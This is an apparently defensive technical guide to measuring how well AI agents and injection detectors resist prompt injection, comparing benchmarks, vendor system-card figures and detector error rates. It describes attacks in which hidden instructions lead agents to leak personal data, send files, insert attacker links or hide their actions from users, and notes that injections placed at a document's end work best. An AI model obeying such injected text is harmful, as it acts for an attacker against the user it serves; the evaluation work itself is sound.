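In the 2024 study, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues explain that weak models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. In one case, the attacker wanted the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to an outsider. GPT-4o often did one of these but never both, so the recorded attack success rate (ASR) was 0%. The ASR can therefore miss attacks that harm the user, such as one that leaks the details without booking the hotel.

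The last row of the comparison between A and B controls for this problem. B can complete only two of the attacker's five tasks when the user asks for them directly, so the attack could plausibly have succeeded in only 40 of its 100 pairs. If all four successes came from those 40, the attack succeeded in 10% of the pairs where B was able to complete the attacker's task, the same rate as for A. AgentDojo includes this kind of check, and Hofer and colleagues describe it as a baseline for what is achievable under the best conditions.

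The adjusted rate is rough, because four successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%. It also ignores partial success. Evaluators should record whether the agent began the attacker's task, for example by searching for the attachment, and whether it finished. An agent that begins the task but fails may well succeed after the next model upgrade.

### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

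Gray Swan's indirect-injection contest used a stricter definition of success than AgentDojo. For an attack to succeed in most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and give the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check the action and a language model to score the answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, where scores above 7 passed. They based this threshold on earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the program and two used only the language model.

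The published rates are lower because an attack counts as successful only if the harmful action also passes the language model's check. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts produced the harmful action, and about 53% of those passed the check, which gives the published attack success rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of the harmful actions passed, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that roughly 2% of attempts produced the action. Gemini was therefore 17 times as vulnerable as Opus by the published rates, but only about eight times as vulnerable when all harmful actions are counted.

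The action rate is the relevant measure for the company's confidential attachment, because mentioning the leak in the summary doesn't help much once the assistant has sent the file. If the assistant has only marked a message as read, a user who learns of it can easily undo the damage, so concealment matters more.

Gray Swan's scenarios also differ from AgentDojo's in that the harmful action always resembles what the agent is already doing. An agent sorting email has a reason to mark messages as read, so an instruction to do so doesn't stand out.

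The software developer Simon Willison describes a challenge that is closer to a real email attack, in which the sender knows much less than the contest's participants did. People made about 6,000 attempts to get an email agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret, and nobody succeeded. The agent had explicit instructions not to reveal credentials or run commands because of anything in an email. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one agent and one obviously sensitive goal. The volume of incoming mail also led Google to suspend the agent's account, so an attacker who wanted to cause disruption would have succeeded. Willison still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

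### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a document on the model's safety tests, that its models do so well on most public injection benchmarks that the scores no longer distinguish one model from the next. It has therefore replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark with a newer one, which Gray Swan built with government institutes and several developers, including Anthropic.

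The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Contest participants wrote the attacks, and the organisers kept those that worked on several models. The benchmark measures the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. For Opus 5, this was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 3.1% and 20.0%. Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate of any model from a developer other than Anthropic, at 16.5% within 15 attempts.

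Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include them. This difference would, if anything, improve the other companies' results. The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable with the rest because participants had attacked that model directly in the contest that supplied the attacks.

The set of attacks is also fixed, so Anthropic runs adaptive tests too. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker is Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. In the browser test, professional testers supplied the attacks. The table shows the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking. The safeguards are classifiers that inspect incoming content. The browser test also uses a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

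| Setting | Attempts per scenario | ASR per attempt | Scenarios with a success | ASR per attempt with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Coding and computer use have nearly the same attack success rate per attempt, but the successful attacks in coding were spread over a third of the scenarios, while those in computer use all came from one. A developer could fix one vulnerable scenario fairly easily, but successes spread across scenarios suggest a more general weakness.

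Results in one setting also may not predict results in another. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was slightly harder to attack than Opus 5 in coding, with an attack success rate of 0.45%, but its rate in the browser was 29.7% without safeguards. A company whose email assistant opens links should therefore look for a browser result.

The zeros in the bottom row, which led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, don't show that the problem is solved. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. The model also had its strongest safeguards switched on. Anthropic's injection results include no utility figures, so they don't show how many legitimate actions the safeguards blocked.

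Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) rates the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. It also cautions that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

### Why OpenAI's figures are not comparable

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. In tests of indirect injection, the average attack success rate was 3.77%.

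*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. If the figures are right, about 2.9% of the indirect attacks succeeded. They come from a press account, so a buyer should check them against the prompt-injection section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7.

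The developers used different attacks and scenarios, so the gap between this 2.9% and the 0.2% for Opus 5 doesn't show that Anthropic's model is 14 times as secure. Gray Swan's set contains only attacks that had already worked on several models, which makes it harder than a random selection of attempts. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red both to train and to test its production models. This is a sensible way to train a model, but GPT-Red's success rate may understate what an unfamiliar attacker could achieve.

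Both tests cover the three versions of GPT-5.6, so their results show how much the choice of test matters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a capable lower-cost model and Luna as the fastest and cheapest.

| Model | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | OpenAI's indirect-injection tests, average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
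| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

Gray Swan's benchmark and OpenAI's tests rank the three models in opposite orders. The flagship is the hardest to attack on Gray Swan's benchmark and the easiest in OpenAI's tests. The smaller models may have looked more secure in OpenAI's tests because they failed more of the attacker's tasks. The differences in OpenAI's column are also small and could be partly due to chance. Since the two tests disagree about the order of three models from the same developer, nobody should compare two developers by using one test for the first and the other test for the second.

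Developers also differ in what they publish. VentureBeat compared their documents around the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection tests in four settings, while OpenAI reported a single score in one setting. Google published no injection test results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used AgentDojo. OpenAI has since added the GPT-Red results. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI described several of its indirect-injection benchmarks as saturated, with accuracy above 97%. At that level, nearly three in every hundred attacks can still succeed, which is a lot for an assistant that reads thousands of emails a day.

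Models can be compared better when one tester runs the same attacks on all of them. Gray Swan now publishes such results in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, reports how often 15 attacks were enough to compromise each model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 2.3%, with Anthropic's models close behind, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

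According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan pays for these public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. It also develops other tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia ranked last on injection, which does not suggest favouritism. Google's strong result is particularly useful to buyers because its earlier documents contained no information about injection.

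### Longer documents

Real mailboxes contain long threads and attachments. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The four tasks are reviewing a scientific paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change and summarising an email thread. Each task has 100 synthetic examples. The researchers repeated the tests on real documents, including emails from the energy company Enron.

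To isolate the effect of length, the experiment used the same paper, attack and model throughout and varied only how much of the paper the model received. The attacker wanted a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) without a defence and with the two defences that worked best on short texts. PromptLocate finds and removes injected text, and Meta SecAlign 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to ignore such text.

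| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | Meta SecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

Length made a large difference to how well the defences worked, but little difference to the undefended model, which followed the hidden instructions almost every time. With samples of about 100, the rise from 13% to 19% could be chance, but the rise from 2% to 78% could not.

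However, the values in the bottom row are probably averages over all four tasks, not the results its label suggests, because they match those averages for every defence in the study. Liu and colleagues separately report results for full papers of 100% with no defence, 56% with PromptLocate and 100% with Meta SecAlign 8B. If those are the right values, length has an even larger effect than the published comparison shows.

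Liu and colleagues also argue that older benchmarks overestimate how well defences work, because Meta SecAlign 8B had an attack success rate of 0% on AgentDojo and 78% on their own benchmark. Length can't fully explain this gap. They describe earlier benchmarks as using tens to a few hundred tokens, but AgentDojo's tasks include up to 7,000 tokens of data, and the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and goals. The comparison within a single paper is therefore stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues caution that their results for the 8B model may not apply to the larger Meta SecAlign.

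Attacks also succeeded more often when the hostile text came at the end. In code reviews, the ASR was 53% when the instruction came at the beginning and 87% when it came at the end. For email threads, the figures were 62% and 70%. Debenedetti and colleagues likewise found that injections near the end of a tool's output worked best.

Newer models were also vulnerable. The most effective attack, which impersonated someone in authority, had an average ASR of 61% on GPT-5.6 over the four tasks, compared with 8% without an attack. This is far above the single-attempt rate of 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark, but the two tests measure different things. In LongPIBench, the model has no tools, and the attack succeeds if certain content appears in its answer.

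For email, the main criterion is whether the summary includes the attacker's link. An accurate summary of a message written as if from the IT department might well include its link, so some of these successes could be ordinary summarising. GPT-4.1 almost never included the link when the attack was a plain instruction, but included it 68% of the time when the message invoked authority. The run without an attack can't show whether the model followed the instruction or only summarised the message, because it contains no link to copy. A better control would be the same official-looking message with the link but without the instruction.

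Liu and colleagues did not test agents that use tools. The company could combine their design with AgentDojo's by placing the "pineapple" sentence at the beginning, middle and end of a long email thread, then checking the log of outgoing mail as before.

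## Testing a prompt-injection detector

The number of successful attacks on the whole email assistant depends on both its filter and the model behind the filter, so it doesn't measure how well the filter alone works.

Suppose two systems each receive 1,000 hostile emails. In the first, Filter A stops 900, and the model obeys 20 of the other 100. In the second, Filter B stops only 500, but a more resistant model obeys 20 of the other 500. Both systems have an ASR of 2%. If the company put Filter B in front of the first model, which obeys one attack in five, about 100 attacks would succeed instead of 20.

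The ASR also excludes legitimate emails that the filter blocks. Shire and Kim point out that such a block is final. When a model refuses a user's request, by contrast, the user can often rephrase it. In their tests, Shire and Kim count an attack as successful if the detector lets it through, whatever the main model would then do.

### Recognising an injection and resisting it

A language model can recognise an injection and still follow it. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fifteen models labelled web pages as attacked or harmless and, in a separate test, carried out tasks on such pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged that injection in the labelling test. Some of this overlap may reflect over-flagging, since the strong detectors also flagged many harmless pages. Even so, how well a model detects attacks is a poor guide to whether it will resist them.

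*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) offers a possible explanation based on five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the main test model, Qwen3-4B, a simple classifier could detect an attack from the model's internal activity in the early layers. Until layer 19, however, changing that activity had almost no effect on whether the model obeyed the attack. Recognizing an attack and obeying it therefore seem to depend on different stages of processing, at least in small models.

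A model can also resist an injection without recognising it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes agents that ignore an injected instruction because it is unrelated to their current task, and calls this incidental bypass. If the email assistant ignores the "pineapple" instruction for this reason, it may still obey an instruction that fits its task better.

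This distinction matters for detectors that read the main model's internal activity instead of the text. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compares five such methods on two open models. Methods trained to detect the presence of an injection were generally better at separating failed attacks from harmless inputs, while methods based on signals such as the model's attention patterns were better at separating successful attacks from harmless inputs. Evaluators should therefore report recall separately for successful and failed attacks, because a detector that mostly catches attacks the main model would have ignored anyway adds little protection.

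### Preparing the test

Collections of attacks contain many near-copies, because people reuse published attacks and generate variants of them. If one variant is in the training data and another is in the test data, the test partly measures what the detector has memorized. Shire and Kim therefore keep every paraphrase and disguised version of an example in the same part of the data as the original. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) does the same with what it calls lineage groups, and warns that near-copies also make results look more certain than they are, since rewordings of one attack are not independent tests.

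The evaluator then chooses the threshold on validation data, separate from the training and test data, and keeps it fixed. Choosing it on the test data would give the detector an advantage that it won't have in use. Shire and Kim choose the threshold with the highest F1. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* chooses the one with the highest recall among those with an FPR of at most 5%. In *Gate AI*, an evaluation of their own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) allow an FPR of at most 1% and apply one threshold to all 16 benchmarks. They also compare detectors only at equal FPRs, which is good practice because any detector can catch more attacks by flagging more inputs.

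With the threshold fixed, the evaluator tests four kinds of input:

- Ordinary attacks and harmless inputs, from the same sources as the validation data. These give the most favourable result.
- Harmless inputs that resemble attacks, such as an email from the IT department explaining what prompt injection is.
- Obfuscated attacks, in which odd spellings or invisible characters disguise the text.
- Inputs from new domains and in new formats, such as legal correspondence, or an email inside a block of data from another program.

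*BrowseSafe++* tested detectors on several views of the same web pages and found that a detector could miss an attack in one view and catch it in another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first in all three text views, but the order of the other strong models changed substantially between views. Emails also have several versions, including the HTML source and the text a person sees, so the company should test its filter on the version the assistant will read.

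Tests with harmless look-alikes go back to NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of injections, which Hao Li and Xiaogeng Liu introduced in 2024. A detector that reacts to those words alone will flag the prompts. When Munirathinam (2026) added a component to a combined filter in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, it caused no additional false alarms on 56 ordinary harmless prompts, but the false-positive rate on NotInject rose from 0.9% to 3.8%. According to Shire and Kim, Li and Liu cautioned that prompts built around trigger words may understate the problem of false alarms on realistic text.

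### What each metric hides

Suppose the company tests its filter on 200 attacks and 800 harmless emails. The filter flags 190 of the attacks and 8 of the harmless emails.

| Metric | Definition | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Flagged attacks / all attacks | 190/200 = 95% | False alarms: a filter that flags everything has a recall of 100% |
| FPR | Flagged harmless inputs / all harmless inputs | 8/800 = 1% | Missed attacks, and which harmless inputs the filter blocks |
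| Precision | Flagged attacks / all flagged inputs | 190/198 = 96% | Missed attacks, and its dependence on how common attacks are in the test |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.955 | Which kind of error is more common, and the same dependence |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | Chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input | Requires the scores | Whether the chosen threshold is any good |

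The ROC curve plots recall against FPR at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 if every attack scores higher than every harmless input, and 0.5 if the scores are random. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors whose thresholds were set in different ways, but it gives equal weight to thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose 2% of harmless emails score higher than every attack, and the other 98% score lower than every attack. The AUC is high, at 0.98, but if the company can tolerate an FPR of only 1%, the filter will catch no attacks.

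### False alarms when attacks are rare

One email in five was an attack in the company's test, but the share in real mail is likely to be far smaller. Suppose the filter keeps its 95% recall and 1% false positive rate, and 100 out of a million incoming emails contain injections.

| | Injections | Harmless emails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Passed | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
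| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is now 95 / 10,094, or about 0.9%, compared with 96% in the test. F1 has fallen from 0.955 to 0.019, although the filter hasn't changed. At 30 seconds each, checking all the flagged emails would take about 84 hours.

For half of the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to be about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless emails. Few test sets are large enough to demonstrate this, because showing with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) likewise argues for judging detectors at fixed low FPRs, since even a modest rate can make a filter unusable when most inputs are harmless.

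Low precision is easier to tolerate if false alarms do little harm. A company might let the assistant read flagged emails but not send anything in response, so that a false alarm takes a few seconds of the user's time instead of causing them to lose a message.

### PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench to measure both kinds of error under several conditions. Its main collection has 35,000 prompts, and 3,918 of these form the ordinary test set. The benchmark also has five stress sets. The table shows how DeBERTa-v3, the strongest detector they trained, performed on each.

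| Stress set | Inputs | Contents | Result for DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless look-alikes | 1,472 | Harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar subjects | 38.3% flagged |
| Obfuscated attacks | 405 | Attacks with substituted or invisible characters | 98.7% caught |
| Balanced attack types | 2,297 | Six types of attack in similar numbers, plus harmless prompts | 95.8–100% of each type caught |
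| New domains | 2,000 | Medical, legal and financial texts and computer code | F1 of 0.960 |
| New formats | 1,998 | Prompts wrapped as data, buried in other text or given an official-looking prefix | 81.1% of harmless inputs flagged |

The training data already contained the same kinds of disguise as the obfuscated attacks, so the high recall on those attacks is less impressive. The 81.1% comes from a hard test, because the harmless inputs in that set were taken from the look-alikes and were difficult even before the change of format. Shire and Kim did not have independent annotators check that the prompts stayed harmless after the changes, which matters most for the official-looking prefix.

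The researchers tested seven detectors, three of which they trained on the benchmark's training data. Two of these three, DeBERTa-v3 and DistilBERT, are small language models adapted for classification, and the third only assigns weights to words and word pairs. ProtectAI's detector and DeBERTa-PI are ready-made injection detectors, while Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 are safety classifiers with a broader purpose. In the table, 872 of the look-alikes come from public collections of prompts and conversations, and 600 were written for the benchmark.

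| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | Public look-alikes flagged | Written look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word weights | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

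DeBERTa-v3 had the highest F1 but blocked nearly a third of the public look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that resemble injections. Its false positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts was only 1.2%, so testing on those alone would not have revealed this weakness.

The top three detectors have an advantage on F1 because the test prompts came from the same sources as their training data. Shire and Kim set the thresholds differently for each group, so a gap between groups may reflect the threshold rather than the detector's ability. They therefore compare F1, recall and FPR only within each group. The figures for the ready-made detectors still show how they would perform if a company installed them unchanged. At its default threshold, ProtectAI's detector flagged 8.3% of the public look-alikes and caught 85.8% of the ordinary attacks, rates that some companies might find acceptable.

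#### Why a different threshold doesn't help

Shire and Kim tested their three trained detectors at every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002, looking for an F1 of at least 0.95 together with an FPR of at most 10% on the public look-alikes. No threshold achieved both for any detector in any of five training runs. With F1 at 0.95 or more, the lowest FPR averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 24.1% for the word-weight detector and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

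Raising the threshold clears only inputs with borderline scores, and there were few of those. In one training run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 62.8% of the look-alikes a score of 0.1 or lower and 32.1% a score of 0.9 or higher, which left about 5% in between.

The 0.95 F1 requirement is a choice, though, and some companies would accept lower recall. When Shire and Kim dropped it and chose the threshold using the correct labels, DistilBERT caught 78.9% of attacks while flagging at most 5% of the look-alikes. Nobody can set a deployed filter's threshold that way, so this is an optimistic limit. The results also don't rule out good detectors, because the full comparison covered only three small detectors trained on one collection.

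#### Training on harmless look-alikes

One remedy is to train the detector on more harmless look-alikes. Shire and Kim added 419 that were similar in style to the 600 in the test but did not overlap with them.

| Detector | Written look-alikes flagged | Public look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, before | 48.1% | 31.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3, after | 0.1% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, before | 48.4% | 46.1% |
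| DistilBERT, after | 1.2% | 39.0% |

The extra training almost eliminated false alarms on the written prompts but had very little effect on the public ones. DistilBERT's false-alarm rate on the public prompts fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant across the five training runs. Using 100, 200 or 300 added prompts instead of 419 made no consistent difference. Shire and Kim did not test whether adding prompts from public sources would work better.

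A vendor could therefore train a detector on harmless prompts that contain trigger words, test it on similar prompts and truthfully report almost no false alarms. Buyers should ask where the harmless test prompts came from.

Shire and Kim attribute the false alarms mainly to wording that looks like an instruction, such as a request to play a role. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59.1% of public look-alikes with such wording and 24.7% of the others. The source of the prompt had a smaller, separate effect. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 37.0% of the look-alikes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations that supplied no harmless training prompts, but only 4.7% of those from Dolly, whose prompts had appeared in training in paraphrased form. GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased every harmless training prompt, so the detector may have learned in part to treat a language model's smooth phrasing as harmless,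 which would make it more likely to flag text that people typed themselves.

#### What the rates mean for a company

Shire and Kim caution that the FPR on a stress set does not predict the FPR in deployment. The deployment FPR depends on how much of the real traffic resembles the stress set. Suppose DeBERTa-v3 flagged 31.4% of a company's security-related emails and 1.24% of the rest. If one email in 50 concerned security, the overall FPR would be 0.02 × 31.4% + 0.98 × 1.24%, or about 1.8%. In an IT department where half the emails concerned security, it would be about 16%. These figures are only illustrative, because the prompts in PIDS-Bench are not emails.

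The type of error also varies by domain. DistilBERT caught 43.5% of attacks phrased in the language of computer code but at least 99% in the medical, legal and financial domains. In the legal domain, however, its false-alarm rate averaged 25.4% and varied widely between training runs.

All the inputs are single messages in English. The simulated attacker draws from six types of attack and never sees the detector's response, so the recall figures don't apply to attackers who adapt to the detector.

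### Long emails

Most of the prompts in these tests are short. Liu and colleagues also ran nine detectors on the long documents in LongPIBench. Each cell gives the FPR followed by the recall.

| Detector | Synthetic emails | Enron emails | Synthetic code reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 43% / 79% | 31% / 50% | 23% / 81% |
| DataSentinel | 77% / 86% | 85% / 93% | 54% / 100% |
| DeBERTa (ProtectAI) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
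| DistilBERT | 100% / 100% | 100% / 97% | 100% / 100% |
| Embedding-based detector | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| PIShield | 0% / 15% | 0% / 33% | 0% / 87% |
| Prompt Guard | 1% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 63% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 95% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 73% / 95% |

A quick way to read the table is to subtract the FPR from the recall. A detector that flags everything or nothing scores zero, because it doesn't distinguish hostile emails from harmless ones. Known-answer detection, the embedding-based detector and ProtectAI's DeBERTa all score zero in every column. PIShield scores 87 points on code reviews but only 15 on synthetic emails, so good results on code don't guarantee good results on emails.

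If a detector flags everything, the two rates can't show whether its threshold is badly placed or it can't distinguish attacks from harmless text. The AUC would help because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

All the attacks impersonated someone in authority. Such messages can read like ordinary office mail, so they are hard to catch for detectors that look for typical injection wording. The samples are also small. An FPR of 0% on 100 harmless emails is consistent with a true rate of nearly 4%, which would mean tens of thousands of false alarms per million harmless emails.

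Liu and colleagues also tried splitting each document into segments and flagging the document if the detector flagged any segment. Short segments increased recall but caused more false alarms, and no segment size gave a good balance. False alarms increase because a document with more segments has more chances to be wrongly flagged. For example, if a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18% of harmless documents with 20 segments (1 − 0.99²⁰).

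### When the detector is confident and wrong

Many filters produce a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. The score can be read as a probability only if the detector is calibrated, so that, for example, about 10% of inputs with a score of 0.1 are attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) examined the scores of ProtectAI's detector and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then kept it fixed on other kinds of input.

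The thresholds transferred badly. ProtectAI's detector flagged 46% of NotInject and 40% of harmless documents from email and table tasks. ProtectAI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69% of injections that told a model to change its behaviour, for instance by answering in another language. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97% of them. All three detectors missed far fewer jailbreak prompts, between 1% and 14%.

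Biswas also measured how confidently the detectors missed attacks. This measure, called severity, is the average of 1 − *p* over the missed attacks, where *p* is the detector's score. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. As Biswas acknowledges, the thresholds explain much of this. A missed attack must score below the threshold, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a threshold of 0.004, so its severity could not have been lower than 0.996.

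On documents with openly harmful injections, such as scams, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an overall calibration error of 0.062, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. The overall error was low because only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks. A detector that gave every input a score of zero would have had an overall error of 60/838, or 0.072, which is only slightly higher.

But a poorly calibrated filter can still be useful. This detector's threshold was so low that it caught 78% of the scams and similar attacks. The error of 0.907 means that nobody should read its score as the probability of an attack. Having a person review only the emails with middling scores would probably miss many attacks, because the detector scores those near zero.

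A separate test shows why evaluators should report AUC along with results at a fixed threshold. Biswas used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, as a detector. On the injections that changed a model's behaviour, it had an AUC of 0.909 but missed 80.5% of attacks at the fixed threshold, where its FPR was 0.1%. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but cause more false alarms. ProtectAI's detector had an AUC of 0.424 on the same set, which is worse than random scores. Even with a threshold chosen for these documents, it missed 99.3% of the attacks at an FPR of 1%, so a company using it would need a different detector.

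The study is a single-author preprint. It includes only 150 behaviour-changing injections, all from one source, and the inputs were very short (a median of 19 tokens), so the exact rates may not carry over to real email.

### Leaving a whole dataset out of training

Separating near-copies does not remove every similarity between training and test data. Each dataset has its own typical formatting, length and vocabulary, and a detector can learn these instead of what an attack looks like.

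In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the effect with 18 datasets and about 105,000 inputs, which covered jailbreaks and harmful requests as well as injections. The detectors were simple classifiers that took a language model's internal activity as input. In ordinary cross-validation, the evaluator divides all the data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been tested. Every dataset therefore appears in both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the evaluator trains on all the datasets except one and tests on that one.

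With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation but 0.912 when the tested dataset was left out of training. The chance that a random harmless input outscored a random attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165. Accuracy on individual datasets fell by about 1 to 25 percentage points, so an average can hide a dataset on which the detector does very badly.

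Part of the reason is that six of the datasets contained only attacks and five only harmless inputs. A detector could classify every text in these datasets correctly just by recognising its source. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source, and it was correct 96.6% of the time. This could be dangerous for an email filter. The Enron emails were among the harmless sources, so a detector trained on such data may learn to treat anything formatted like an email as safe.

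The problem extended beyond those datasets. The average gap in accuracy was 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both attacks and harmless inputs. Standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, didn't close it. The datasets also have to be truly separate. Fomin merged two that used the same password-protection set-up, because leaving out only one would have kept the other in the training data.

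Munirathinam reports an extreme case on a much smaller scale. One detector had an F1 of 1.000 on the synthetic documents released with it but 0.000 on 50 new documents not used in its design. The combined filter still reached 0.815 on the new documents because its other components caught most of the attacks.

A company that buys a detector usually can't retrain it, but it can use its own mail as the left-out dataset if the vendor has never had access to that mail. The company could run the detector on 10,000 recent emails without blocking any, and have someone read the ones it flags. At an FPR of 1%, the detector would flag about 100 emails, nearly all of them probably harmless. The share of the 10,000 emails that were harmless but flagged would be a good estimate of the FPR to expect in use.

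## Choosing the strength of the attack and the number of attempts

If the company's email assistant resists every attack in a test, it may be secure, or the attacks may have been weak. The evaluator therefore has to decide who attacks and how many attempts they get, and should report both with the result.

### Static sets, automated attackers and human testers

Static attacks need the fewest runs because each is tried only once per task. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran five static attacks on 420 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo, which took 2,100 runs per defence. Testing the same pairs with two automated adaptive attackers, each making about 250 attempts per pair, could have taken up to 209,160 runs per defence, so the paper limited its adaptive tests to 40 pairs.

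An automated adaptive attacker can give very different results from one run to the next. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) describes 28 runs of one such tool against GPT-4o-mini, an older model. The random seed, the number that sets the tool's random choices, affected the outcomes more than the tool's settings did and produced an eightfold spread. Comparing two defences therefore requires several runs against each.

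Results from human testers are the hardest to repeat. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. In one challenge, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, and 23.8% succeeded with the Prompt Guard filter. The increase more likely reflects who took part and how much they had practised, since a filter that only removes content is unlikely to make the model behind it easier to attack.

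| | Static set | Automated adaptive attacker | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One run per attack | Up to hundreds of runs per scenario, plus the attacking model | Fees or prizes, and people to run the test |
| Repeatability | High | Moderate, with several seeds | Low |
| What a low ASR supports | The system resists these particular attacks | The system resists this search method within this number of attempts | These people did not break the system in the time they had |

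A high ASR is easier to interpret because it shows a weakness wherever the attacks came from. The static set is therefore a sensible place to start. If last year's attacks still work on the assistant, the company doesn't need to pay anyone to find new ones.

### Why a published attack set loses value

Once an attack set is public, developers can train their models on it or on near-copies of it. Suppose a public set contains 100 hostile emails in three styles, and 30 of them work on the assistant. The developer trains the model on the set, and the attack success rate falls from 30% to 0%. Evaluators can no longer use the set to tell whether the model has learned to ignore instructions from third parties or only to recognise the three styles. If it has only learned to recognise the styles, an attacker who uses a fourth will succeed as often as before.

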